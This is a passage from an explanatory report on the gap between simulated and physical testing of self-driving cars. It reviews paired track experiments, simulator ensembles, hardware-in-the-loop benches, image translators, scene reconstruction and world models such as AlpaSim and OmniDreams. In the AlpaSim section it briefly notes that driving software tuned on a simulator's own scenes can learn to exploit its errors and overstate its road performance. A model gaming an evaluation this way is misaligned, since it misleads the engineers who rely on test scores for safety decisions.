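The participants had waited longer, which let the car come closer, so the shorter distance does not indicate bolder behaviour. Martín Serrano and colleagues combined four of the measures and calculated a certainty of over 99% that, without the light signal, people were more cautious in virtual reality. Their method assumes that the measures are independent, but waiting longer shortens the distance, so this certainty is overstated. The separate results still suggest greater caution.

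A pedestrian model based on the virtual crossings would step out later than real people do, so the driving software would encounter fewer early crossings than on a real street. The virtual tests would also exaggerate the value of the light signal, because participants relied more on the light in virtual reality and more on how the car braked in reality.

Applying a correction from this experiment to other crossings would be unwise. The study had few participants, one approaching car and only sunny weather. Half of the participants had never worn a headset before, and the virtual scene updated only 15 to 20 times a second. A backup driver also sat in the real car, which may have reassured the participants.

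### Average realism and rare behaviour

Whether simulated road users must behave like typical ones depends on what the test is for. If testers decide in advance that a pedestrian will step out at 5 km/h, they need to know only that a person could move that way and, if the simulated pedestrian can react to the car, that the reaction is realistic.

Average behaviour matters much more when testers want to estimate how often a car will crash, but getting the average right is not enough. Suppose real drivers' time gaps follow a bell curve with an average of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. About 0.8% of drivers then leave less than 0.8 seconds. If the simulation has the same average but a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, only 0.13% do. The simulation would contain about a sixth as many of these dangerous followers, but a score averaged over all drivers would hardly change because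 most drivers behave almost as before.

Testers can produce rare behaviour more often by steering a simulated road user towards a collision, as Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did. In their tests, this road user hit the planner's car in 42% of cases. But a car is not necessarily unsafe because it cannot avoid somebody who is trying to hit it, so testers need a limit on what they can reasonably expect of it.

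Liu and colleagues took such a limit from human driving. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and ranked their test cases by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. They classed a case as high-risk if it required braking as hard as the hardest 1% of human responses, and excluded cases that required harder braking than any recorded driver managed. Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases. In a similar set of 33 cases with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, it had a collision rate of 79%. This result reveals a serious weakness, but calculating a crash rate from it would require an estimate of how often pedestrians cross like this.

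## Whether simulated passes and failures recur in physical tests

Developers measure errors in simulated brakes, cameras and traffic mainly to find out whether a car that passes a simulated test would also pass the physical one. A more direct method is to run the same test in simulation and on a physical car, then compare the pass/fail results. Few published experiments do this with a complete driving system, and their results vary with the car, the software and the difficulty of the tests.

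### A hesitating pedestrian and a full-size car

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* searched for failures in simulation and then repeated some of the tests on a track. A Lincoln MKZ running Apollo turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy walked into the road at 1 m/s, stopped, and walked on. The tests varied when the dummy set off, how far it walked before stopping and how long it stood still. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the dummy came within 2.5 metres of each other.

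Of 1,294 simulated variants, about 2% were unsafe. The team chose seven variants for the track and drove them 23 times.

| Simulated result | Variants | Safe track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe variants | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe variants nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated and track verdicts matched in 19 of the 23 runs (83%), with three false alarms and one case of false confidence. One of the unsafe runs ended in a collision. Unsafe variants were rare in the simulator, and more than half of the track runs based on them were also unsafe, so the simulation was useful for choosing track tests.

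The experiment provides much weaker evidence that a simulated pass is reliable. In the run with false confidence, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation. One of the five runs in the last row of the table came within 2.79 metres, 29 centimetres from the limit, compared with 5.45 metres in the simulation. Five safe runs out of five are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 45%.

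Simulated passes were so common that even a low failure rate among them would matter. If 1% of them failed on the track, and simulated failures recurred as often as in this experiment, the simulator would miss about 44% of all physical failures. The team would have needed many more track runs of simulated passes to rule this out.

Some of the disagreement comes from the track test. An operator started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown, and the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five runs of one variant. With that much variation, even a perfect simulator could not have matched every run.

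The researchers also replayed the track data to investigate why the six runs were unsafe. They attributed four to the planning software, which kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first, and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. In the remaining run, which ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. One of the four planning failures occurred in the same variant as the collision. If the simulated failure of that variant had a single cause, it can have matched the cause of only one of these two runs, although both were unsafe. A developer who fixed the simulated failure might therefore leave the other cause in place.

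### Emergency braking behind another car

In *Virtual Simulation Based Assessment of ADAS in Consumer Tests by openPASS*, Fahrenkrog, Hammouda and colleagues compared simulated and physical emergency braking at BMW. They used openPASS, an open-source simulator, to run 22 Euro NCAP scenarios in which a car approaches another from behind. The car in front stood still in nine scenarios, drove at a constant 20 km/h in nine, and braked in four. They had recordings of two track runs for each scenario.

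When the car in front stood still or drove steadily, neither the simulated nor the real car hit it. When the car in front braked, the simulated car hit it in three of the four scenarios, but the real car did so in only one of eight runs. At least two of the three simulated collisions were therefore false alarms.

Each simulated verdict can be compared with both track runs, which gives 44 comparisons. At least 37 (84%) agree, but a simulator that never predicted a collision would have agreed in 43.

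Large errors did not change the pass-or-fail result in the easier scenarios. Behind the steadily moving car, the simulated car ended up about 2 metres from the target and the real one between 4 and 8 metres. The braking scenarios left less room for error. If both cars are driving at 50 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s², a following car that can brake at 9 m/s² must be braking fully within about 1.3 seconds to avoid a collision. In this scenario, the simulated car started braking later than the real one, built up its deceleration more slowly, and crashed.

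The comparison does not isolate the simulator's own error, because the team simulated a simplified braking function, used ideal sensors and had not optimised the vehicle model for the study. Ideal sensors usually make a test easier, so the simplified function or the vehicle model probably caused the false alarms.

Saraswat, Vishe and Singh (2026), in *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features*, conclude that simulation could replace physical tests for selected regulated driver assistance functions. They compared a calibrated simulator with proving-ground tests on measures that included brake response time, distance between vehicles, sideways deviation and system activation. The two kinds of test were highly interchangeable in a number of scenarios.

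Simulated passes and failures could plausibly recur in physical versions of standard tests with fixed manoeuvres. However, even when the simulated and physical measurements agree closely, the verdicts can differ if a result is near the pass/fail limit. Selecting the scenarios that match after seeing the results is also risky, because some will match by chance. New paired simulated and physical tests of the selected scenarios would show whether the agreement holds.

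### A model car and its virtual copy

Small vehicles let researchers run many more physical tests, including ones in which the car leaves the road. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three types of neural network that steer from camera images, using a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track and virtual copies of both. In normal conditions, all three kept the car on the track for 50 laps, both on the real track and in simulation.

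The team then altered the camera images while the car was driving, for example by adding blur or artificial fog. They tested 19 kinds of alteration at five strengths on three networks, which gave 285 pairs of one-lap tests, with one simulated and one physical test in each pair. They scored each failure by how early the car left the track and whether it returned. The score was the same in 165 pairs (58%), worse in reality in 76 and worse in simulation in 44.

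Pass/fail verdicts agreed more often than these scores. Of the 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car. The published totals also imply that about 18 tests that failed in simulation passed on the physical car, so the verdicts agreed in about 85% of the pairs. Most of the altered images made the physical car fail, so always predicting failure would have been right 72% of the time.

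Simulated pass rates were higher than physical ones for some image alterations and lower for others. With altered contrast, brightness or colour saturation, the network DAVE-2 passed 7 of 15 simulated tests and 1 of 15 physical ones. With added noise, it passed 5 of 20 simulated tests and 7 of 20 physical ones. An overall agreement rate would therefore be a poor guide to the simulator's reliability for a particular kind of image.

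In another 36 pairs, the team added patterns designed to mislead the network. The car did worse in simulation than in reality in 16 pairs and worse in reality in none, so Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. The evidence for this is weak, because the simulated car passed only four of the 36 tests, and only those four could have shown a simulated pass becoming a physical failure.

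The team also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat physically. They measured the network's uncertainty by switching off random parts of it and recording how much its steering command varied. Repeating only the 42 passes with above-median uncertainty would have revealed 21 of the 25 physical failures, whereas a random selection of the same size would have revealed about 12. The researchers report that this method misses 5%, but they count the four missed failures as a share of all 86 tests, and those four are 16% of the failures.

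The main weakness of the experiment is that the simulated and physical cars used networks with the same architecture but trained separately, one on simulated images and the other on real ones. The differences in verdict thus reflect differences in training as well as simulator errors, so a developer who tests one network in both settings may find a larger or smaller gap.

### The same software in four set-ups

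*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* avoids this problem by using the same software throughout. The researchers drove a model car around obstacles in four setups: physical tests, pure simulation, tests in which the physical car received simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, which adds virtual objects to real sensor data. They tested an end-to-end network trained on real camera images and a modular system that found obstacles with a depth sensor. The table gives the number of failed runs.

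| Test | System | Physical | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straight sections | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles in and just after a bend | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | Modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | End-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
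| | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

In the lecture slides *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco (2026) concludes that simulation makes end-to-end systems look worse than they are and modular systems look better. This is true of the test with the bend, but in the unfamiliar room simulation made the end-to-end network look better than it was, probably because the simulated images did not reproduce the visual changes that confused it in reality. The simulator thus produced false alarms for this network in one test and false confidence in the other, and no single correction could fix both.

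To find out why the modular system failed in the bend, the researchers bypassed its perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight physical and all eight simulated runs, and the average difference between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The physical failures therefore came from perception, and the simulated depth sensor was too good to reproduce them.

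Mixed reality had the same number of failures as physical driving in every test. Its advantage over simulated sensors is clear for the end-to-end network but not for the modular system, where the difference between two and four failures in eight runs could easily be due to chance. The larger difference, between no failures in simulation and four in physical driving, is also less certain than it looks, because all four failures would fall among the physical runs about 4% of the time if both had the same failure rate.

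### When simulators disagree

Many developers cannot run enough paired tests, so researchers have asked whether a second simulator could serve as a check. In one example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), a car with a lane-keeping system drove a 70-metre road with three bends. It stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

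Such disagreements are common. When the team used one simulator to search for roads on which the car would fail, an average of only 47% of the failures occurred in all three simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier comparison of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, in which tests of a pedestrian-detection system also had inconsistent results.

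Biagiola and colleagues propose combining two general-purpose simulators, which they call "digital siblings". Their software generates test roads separately in each simulator and then runs each set in the other. It groups roads with similar features, combines the results, and predicts a failure only where the simulators agree. They used the simulators Udacity and BeamNG to predict how three lane-keeping networks would perform in a virtual copy of a small car.

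The pair predicted failures in the virtual copy better than either simulator did alone. According to Stocco's slides, the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.94 for the pair, depending on the network, and between 0.39 and 0.79 for the single simulators. Sorokin and colleagues ran both simulators during the search itself and favoured roads on which their results agreed. On average, 70% of the failures found this way occurred in all three simulators, compared with 65% for digital siblings.

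Neither study checked its predictions with a physical car, so these results are evidence only about simulators. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators comes from a defect in the driving system. This assumption is reasonable only if the simulators make different mistakes.

Suppose a car would fail 100 out of 1,000 scenarios in physical tests. Each of two simulators finds 80 of these failures and produces 90 false alarms, so a failure in one simulator is real only 47% of the time. If their errors are independent, both simulators will report a failure in 64 scenarios that the car would physically fail and 9 that it would pass, so a shared failure is real 88% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, the second simulator adds no information and the figure stays at 47%.

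In the model-car experiment, the end-to-end network failed all five runs through the bend in pure simulation and all five with a real car and simulated sensors, but it passed all five physical runs. The first two set-ups gave the same wrong result because they used the same simulated images. Different simulators can also share faults. If all of them model lidar that never misses an obstacle, they will all pass a system whose real lidar sometimes misses one. Udacity and Donkey even share a game engine, Unity.

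Reporting a failure only when both simulators agree also means missing more real failures. In the example with independent errors, one simulator misses 20 of the 100 real failures, but the pair misses 36. The rule suits developers who want to avoid chasing false alarms, but it would be a bad way to decide that a car is safe. For that decision, it makes more sense to treat a failure in either simulator as a reason for a physical test. Some scenarios that pass in both simulators still need physical tests to find errors the simulators share.

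### How component errors cancel or compound

Errors in different components can cancel, as the two faults in the brake model did at a single speed. Suppose a simulated detector recognises a pedestrian 70 milliseconds too late, and the simulated brakes are 10% too strong. At 50 km/h, the late detection adds about 1 metre to the stopping distance and the stronger brakes remove about 1 metre, so the simulated car stops about where the real car does. If the real car needs half a metre more than the available distance to stop, both cars hit the pedestrian.

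Suppose the developers correct the detector but not the brakes. The simulated car now stops half a metre before the pedestrian, while the real one still hits them. Correcting the detector has made the simulation's verdict wrong, although it was right before. Manivasagam and colleagues' lidar experiment may be a real example of errors cancelling in this way, because deleting missed points helped only once the distances were also correct. Developers therefore need to repeat the closed-loop comparison after every improvement.

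Errors can also add up. If the simulated detector responds 70 milliseconds too early and the simulated brakes are 10% too strong, the simulated car stops about 2 metres shorter than the real one. When the real car overshoots by 1.5 metres, the two errors together turn a collision into a pass, though neither would change the result alone.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) demonstrated a further limitation of average component scores, using a full-size Volkswagen Passat. They altered recorded camera or lidar data in 72 ways and measured the effects. They then applied the alterations that could run in real time while the car drove itself along a city street at 20 km/h. The study compares recordings, rather than simulations, with real driving, but it tests the same assumption that component errors predict the behaviour of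 the whole car.

Larger errors in the software's output often did not lead to worse driving. Randomly thinning the lidar points left the software with only 74% of its original detections on average, yet the car completed the route even with the strongest thinning. Removing some of the laser beams left it with 75%, but the car had a collision at two of the three strengths. With one kind of noise, the software kept 96% of its detections, but the car failed at every strength. Some individual results may be due to chance, but the mismatch also occurred with the camera. Artificial raindrops caused much larger steering errors on recorded images than a filter that removed coarse image detail, but only the filter led to a collision.

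Timing is a likely explanation. In the completed lidar runs, the software detected vehicles within 5 metres at least 94% of the time, but it briefly lost some of them before detecting them again. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that even a short gap can cause a collision, and that repeated gaps prevent the planner from settling on a path. Such gaps barely change an average taken over the whole drive. Similarly, in *Mind the Gap!*, the distributions of steering commands in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars followed different paths. A distribution does not show when each command occurred, and a car that steers slightly too late can leave the road.

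Accurate components are thus neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for matching verdicts, but they make it more likely that the verdicts will also match in untested conditions.

### Why easy tests reveal little

When a car passes a test by a wide margin, matching simulated and physical results rule out only simulation errors larger than that margin. In the obstacle tests on straight sections, both driving systems passed every run in every set-up, so the results from pure simulation always matched the physical ones. Yet in separate tests with identical steering commands, the simulated car's left turns had an average radius of 0.98 metres, compared with 1.79 metres for the real car. The same simulator gave the wrong result for both systems when an obstacle stood in a bend.

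A convincing comparison of simulated and physical tests needs physical failures as well as passes, repeated runs near the boundary between them, and simulated passes that the developers did not choose for being easy. Reporting the margin by which each scenario passed or failed, alongside the verdict, helps readers tell a difficult match from one that almost any simulator would have achieved.

### From model cars to full-size cars

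The agreement rates from model cars are unlikely to apply to full-size ones. The car in *Mind the Gap!* drove at no more than 5 km/h on an indoor track without traffic. In the four-way comparison, the depth sensor had a range of 5 metres, whereas the main lidar on the Passat reaches up to 200 metres. That comparison also used simple tracks and a simulator with limited realism, which its researchers acknowledge may have made the gap larger. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but of a different size.

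Experiments with full-size cars support some of the broader findings. The Lincoln experiment also produced both false alarms and false confidence, and the Passat experiment confirms that component scores can poorly predict how the car will drive. These findings depend mostly on how driving software works in closed loop, which is similar in small and large vehicles. For example, the modular systems in the model car and the Passat both found obstacles by grouping nearby sensor points.

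Stocco's conclusion that perception, rather than vehicle motion, is the main source of failure is harder to generalise because it comes from a slow model car, which is a poor guide to a full-size car's tyres and brakes. In the BMW comparison, the slow build-up of braking contributed to a false collision. In the Lincoln experiment, the researchers attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to perception and four to planning. These findings do not directly contradict Stocco's, because the cause of a failure may differ from the cause of a mismatch with the simulator. Still, they are a good reason not to rely on model-car results to justify improving a full-size car's simulated sensors instead of its simulated brakes.

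## Ways of reducing the gap

Engineers who know where a simulator is wrong can replace the faulty model with a real part, alter the simulated images to look more like real ones, or build the virtual scene from recordings. Each method removes some errors and adds others. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the 179 studies that try to reduce the gap by technique:

| Technique | Studies |
|---|---|
| Connecting real equipment to a simulation | 56 |
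| Generating or altering sensor data and scenes | 41 |
| Modelling other road users | 29 |
| Reconstructing traffic or scenes from recordings, maps or crash reports | 28 |
| Modelling sensor physics | 28 |
| Adapting driving software or control models so that they transfer to a real car | 13 |

Fifteen of the 179 studies use several techniques, so the counts per technique add up to more than 179. Only 99 studies (55%) compare simulation with reality directly. Others show, for example, that a detector scores higher with the new method than without it.

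### Connecting real parts to the simulation

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's own control computer runs the driving software while a simulator supplies the sensor data. This removes errors that arise when a desktop computer runs the software faster than the car could, or runs a neural network in its original form instead of the compressed form used in the car. But the simulation has to keep up with real time, whereas a purely virtual test can stop its clock until the next image is ready. If the control computer is supposed to receive an image every 33 milliseconds and the simulator takes 50 to produce one, the computer will work with an old image. Engineers may then have to simplify the graphics, which makes the images less realistic.

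Testers can also include a real sensor, such as a camera filming a screen, although the screen adds distortion and has limited brightness. For a radar, the test bench receives the transmitted signal and returns a delayed copy, which produces the same reading as an echo from an object. If the bench's electronics take at least 20 nanoseconds to return the signal, the bench cannot imitate anything closer than 3 metres, so it cannot reproduce the end of an emergency stop. Research on such benches is scarce. Lambertenghi and colleagues count three studies with cameras, one with lidar and one with radar.

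A vehicle-in-the-loop bench holds a whole car, with its wheels on rollers. In *Validation of X-in-the-Loop Approaches for Virtual Homologation of Automated Driving Functions*, Riedmaier, Nesensohn and colleagues compared such a bench with a pure simulation, using track tests as the reference. They fitted a Kia Soul with a simple function that follows another car at a set time gap. On the track, satellite navigation and a Wi-Fi link supplied the distance and relative speed, so the function needed no camera or radar. They then replayed the lead car's recorded motion in a simulator, once with the real Kia on rollers and once with a model of it.

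They report the standard deviation of each pair of runs at every moment, averaged over the run. Multiplying by √2 gives the difference between the two runs:

| Difference from the track run | Real car on rollers | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, average | 0.10 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| Distance to the lead car, average | 0.34 m | 0.84 m |
| Distance to the lead car, largest | 1.14 m | 2.07 m |

The real car on rollers was about twice as close to the track result as the simulated car, but this comparison uses only one of the five roller runs. Those runs varied because the automatic gearbox changed gear at different moments. Two of them would typically differ by about 0.6 metres in distance, more than the chosen run differed from the track. With another run, the real car's advantage might have been much smaller.

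Riedmaier and colleagues traced the simulated car's errors to delays, the pedal settings and the robot that pressed the brake pedal, none of which their model included. The bench avoids these errors because it uses real parts, but it adds others. A car held on rollers does not shift its weight as it would on a road, and its tyres grip a roller instead of asphalt. The bench therefore works well for testing the engine, gearbox and brake controls, but poorly for measuring the shortest possible stop.

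Testers can also keep the road contact real by driving the car on an empty track and either feeding virtual traffic into its software or mixing virtual objects into its real sensor data (mixed reality). Both methods let a real car brake for a virtual pedestrian, so no pedestrian is at risk. They are the most common set-ups with real equipment, with 28 studies using vehicle-in-the-loop tests on a road or track and 21 using mixed reality.

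The main new error is delay. The system must measure the car's position, compute the virtual pedestrian's appearance and send the result to the software. If this takes 100 milliseconds longer than a real camera would, a car at 50 km/h starts braking 1.4 metres too late. Engineers can correct most of this error by calculating where the car will be 100 milliseconds later. If they assume constant speed while the car is actually braking at 9 m/s², the calculated position is wrong by about 5 centimetres.

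The virtual object also has to appear in the right place. If the measured heading of the car is off by 0.5°, a virtual pedestrian 50 metres ahead shifts sideways by 44 centimetres, which can move them from the kerb into the road. The system also needs the distance to real objects, or it will draw a virtual pedestrian in front of a real van that should hide them. If the car has both a camera and a lidar, the pedestrian must appear in the data from both. Even then, real drivers nearby cannot react to a virtual car.

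Direct evidence for mixed reality comes mainly from small experiments. In the four-way comparison with a model car, mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as physical driving, but the delay and heading errors described above matter much more at road speeds.

### Making simulated images look real

An image translator is a neural network that changes the appearance of a simulated image while keeping its content. Many translators are generative adversarial networks, which consist of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real images. During training, the generator improves until the discriminator can no longer do so reliably.

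The translator pix2pix learns from matched pairs of images, but CycleGAN does not need them. One of CycleGAN's generators turns simulated images into realistic ones, a second turns them back, and the training penalises any difference between the original and the reconstructed image. This encourages the generators to preserve the content but does not guarantee it. Translators can blend objects together, leave them out or invent them. If a translator removes a distant cyclist, the driving software may fail a test that it would have passed on a road.

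In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) examined whether image quality predicts how perception software will behave. They used both translators for two tasks: detecting vehicles in virtual copies of KITTI street scenes, and steering a model car on an indoor track. They saved each translator at roughly 10%, 50% and 90% of its training, ran the same perception networks on real, simulated and translated images, and calculated 13 measures of image quality.

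For vehicle detection, only the most fully trained CycleGAN brought errors close enough to those on real images that the difference was not statistically significant. For steering, the difference was not significant for CycleGAN at 50% and 90% of its training or for pix2pix at 50%, but it was significant for pix2pix at 90%. More training therefore does not always make a translator better for testing.

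Image quality did not reliably predict steering or detection error. The Fréchet inception distance had a correlation of 0.64 with the steering error but only 0.24 with the detection error. Each correlation is based on six translated sets of images, so even 0.64 could easily be due to chance. Measures that compare single images never had a correlation above about 0.45, and some correlations had the wrong sign. With pix2pix, for example, vehicle images that were structurally more similar to the real ones tended to produce larger detection errors.

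Lambertenghi and Stocco then built a measure for each task. They trained a network to label the parts of an image and compared only the part most relevant to the task, which was vehicles for detection and the road for steering. The measure's correlation with the error was between 0.15 and 0.57 for detection and between 0.31 and 0.44 for steering. It was the only measure that behaved consistently across both tasks. But even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the error, so the measure can help engineers choose a translator but cannot replace running the driving software. The study also used fixed images, so it does not show how a car would drive in closed loop.

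Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, did test translators in closed loop. They compared CycleGAN, style transfer (which copies the textures of one image onto another) and their own translator, SAEVAE. SAEVAE trains a network S to minimise

L = |S(x) − x| + α · |V(S(x)) − S(x)|

where x is a simulated image and V is a second network that has learned to reproduce real images and does so less accurately for other kinds. The first term keeps the translated image close to the original, the second makes it more like a real one, and α sets the balance. If α is too large, S may remove content that is rare in the real images, and such content may be exactly what a test is about.

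In the steering task, artificial images represented reality. The steering networks had an error of 0.52 on simulated images, 0.36 after SAEVAE translated them, and 0.25 on the images that represented reality. SAEVAE thus closed 57% of the difference, CycleGAN 19%, and style transfer none. These results show only that a translator can make one kind of artificial image more like another.

For vehicle detection, Amini and Nejati used real KITTI images. SAEVAE raised the average precision on simulated images from 0.0065 to 0.0079, while CycleGAN lowered it to 0.0038. This evidence is weak because the detector scored only 0.0143 out of 1 on the real images. Lambertenghi and Stocco found the opposite for CycleGAN, although both teams used KITTI and its virtual copy. The teams used different detectors and trained their translators separately, so a good result for one CycleGAN is little reason to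 trust another.

In the closed-loop tests, four steering networks drove on 100 random roads in the simulator BeamNG. With SAEVAE, the average number of times the car left its lane fell by 24% to 40%, depending on the network. A translator that hid every defect in the driving software would reduce failures the most, so fewer failures do not necessarily mean a more accurate simulator. To check whether the reduction was correct, the researchers would have needed to know how often a physical car left its lane on the same roads.

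Translation also takes time. SAEVAE needed 0.05 seconds per image, CycleGAN 0.30 and style transfer 4.69. In a purely virtual test this only slows the simulation down, but with a real car in the loop, the car travels 4.2 metres during a 0.3-second delay at 50 km/h.

Researchers have since moved towards diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Lambertenghi and colleagues count 14 studies that use diffusion models and 12 that use adversarial networks. The 2026 comparison of ten image generators showed that choosing a generator is still a problem, even though the images look better.

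### Rebuilding a street from recordings

Engineers can also start from a recording of a real street. Software works out where the camera was for each image and then adjusts a three-dimensional scene until it reproduces all the images. A neural radiance field stores the scene in a neural network that gives the colour and density at any point. Gaussian splatting stores it as a large number of soft, partly transparent ellipsoids, which a computer can draw faster. With either method, the colour of a pixel is

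C = Σ cᵢ · αᵢ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

where cᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and opacity of the i-th point or ellipsoid along the line of sight, counted from the camera. The product is the share of light that passes everything in front of it.

Reconstructing a scene from recordings of a real street removes many errors in shapes, textures and lighting, but the result is accurate mainly near the recorded path. A camera moving straight ahead sees a distant wall from almost the same direction in every image, so the images contain little information about how far away each patch is. If the software places a patch 12 metres away instead of 10, the image is still correct from the recorded path. But if the simulated car moves a metre to the side, a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view will show the patch about 28 pixels out of place. Surfaces behind parked cars may be missing because the camera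 never recorded them.

*Cam2Sim* by Jannussi and colleagues shows what reconstruction contributes in closed loop. A neural network steered a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a 450-metre residential street in Munich. The same network then drove a virtual version of the street three times with CARLA's own images and three times with images from Gaussian splatting.

| | Real car | CARLA images | Reconstructed images |
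|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 20–23% | 100% |
| Positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | Not reported | 67.3% |
| Average steering jitter (rad/s) | 1.17 | Not reported | 0.87 |

The reconstruction turned three false alarms into correct passes, and the Fréchet inception distance to the real images fell from 246 to 38. But the simulated car was outside the corridor about two-thirds of the time, by half a metre on average. Half a metre can be enough to make a car scrape a parked one. The simulated car also steered more smoothly than the real car, which would make the network look steadier than it is.

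With only three runs, the true completion rate in the reconstructed street could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The street also contained no moving road users. The parked cars were the least accurate part of the virtual street. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their outlines overlapped with the real ones by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.85 for the road.

### AlpaSim

AlpaSim, an open simulator from NVIDIA, uses reconstructed scenes on a much larger scale. Each time the driving software chooses an action, AlpaSim moves the simulated car and renders camera images from the car's new position. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes a public contest based on AlpaSim, with thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. The contest limits the driving software to 16 GiB of graphics memory and requires a new plan every 0.1 seconds, which makes the computing conditions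 more like those in a car.

AlpaSim penalises collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress, rather than comparing the simulated path with the recorded one, which can be misleading. In an example from KE:SAI, a human drove at 100 km/h. Software that safely drives at 70 km/h is on average 18.75 metres from the recorded position, whereas software that swerves off the road at the original speed is on average only 0.90 metres away. Checks of a simulator against a real car have the same problem, because the two paths can be close on average even when the car passes a test in simulation and fails it in reality, or the reverse.

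*Lao Siji* (2026) describes a version of the driver assistance system Openpilot adapted to this contest. In the part of the contest it entered, the other road users replay their recorded movements, so AlpaSim has the faults of replayed traffic there, however realistic its images are. The developers collected practice drives in AlpaSim and chose their final version by its results on a set of AlpaSim scenes. Software developed this way can learn to exploit a simulator's errors, and its score then overstates how well it would drive on a road. The developers also tested their software in HUGSIM and Odyssey, two other simulators with reconstructed scenes. These tests can reveal driving behavior that works only in AlpaSim, but they can't reveal errors that all three simulators share.

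The contest scores rank driving programs inside AlpaSim. The ranking would also hold in reality if the simulator's errors affected all programs equally, but networks differ in how sensitive they are to rendered images. A direct check would be to drive several of the ranked programs in a real car on the streets reconstructed in the simulator, then compare their order and failure rates with the simulated results. KE:SAI has a research vehicle for real-world tests and could collect this data.

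### World models

A reconstruction can show only what a camera recorded, so developers have turned to world models, which generate new images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that works inside AlpaSim. NVIDIA trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. At each step, AlpaSim supplies a simple drawing of the road, with lane lines and a box for every road user. The model generates camera images from this drawing, a written description of the weather and light, and its memory of earlier images.

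Generating the images with a neural network removes the dependence on a recorded path and lets engineers change the weather or add a mattress to the roof of a car. However, the images may not match the simulator's list of objects. If the network fails to draw a pedestrian who is on the list, the software may hit someone it could not have detected, and the test produces a false alarm. If the network draws a pedestrian who is not on the list, the software may brake unnecessarily, or drive through the pedestrian without the simulator recording a collision. A pedestrian who is easier to detect than a real one creates false confidence in the software. Engineers can look for such errors by running an independent detector on the generated images and comparing its results with the list.

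Timing can also be wrong. The single-camera version of OmniDreams generates eight images at a time, which cover 0.27 seconds at its training videos' rate of 30 images a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.7 metres in that time. Unless the simulator can change images within a batch, the effect of a brake command may appear too late. The other road users' paths are fixed in advance, for example by a recording, so using a world model does not automatically make traffic respond to the tested car.

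NVIDIA held back 5,000 video clips for evaluation, with rain, fog, construction sites and other uncommon conditions, and obtained one-minute versions of 300 of them to test whether long videos stay consistent. These clips can show how closely generated images resemble real ones but not, on their own, whether a car would brake at the same moment in both. NVIDIA also reports that a driving network built from OmniDreams had collisions in 4.2% of cases on a dataset of reconstructed drives, compared with 6.9% for its earlier network, Alpamayo 1.5. This result compares two driving networks, so it is not evidence that OmniDreams is an accurate simulator.

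In November 2026, Baidu, which runs driverless taxis in 28 cities, presented Apollo World, a world model meant to simulate complete trips in which other road users react to the taxi. According to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), Baidu drives each new version of its software for more than 700,000 kilometres with a safety operator and releases it to passengers only if no dangerous situation occurs. By the formula for crash-free miles, such a record implies, at 95% confidence, less than one dangerous situation per 234,000 kilometres. These drives test the driving software, not Apollo World, but Baidu could also use them to check Apollo World by running the same software version on virtual copies of the same routes and comparing how often and where the operator would have had to intervene.

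For world models that generate data for several sensors, such as Waymo's, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between the sensors. The rarest events remain the hardest to check because there may be no matching recording to compare with, for example when the model generates an elephant on the road. Engineers can then only test parts of the scene separately, such as the accuracy of generated lidar data for large animals that have been recorded, and extrapolate to the complete scene.

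### Measuring the gap again

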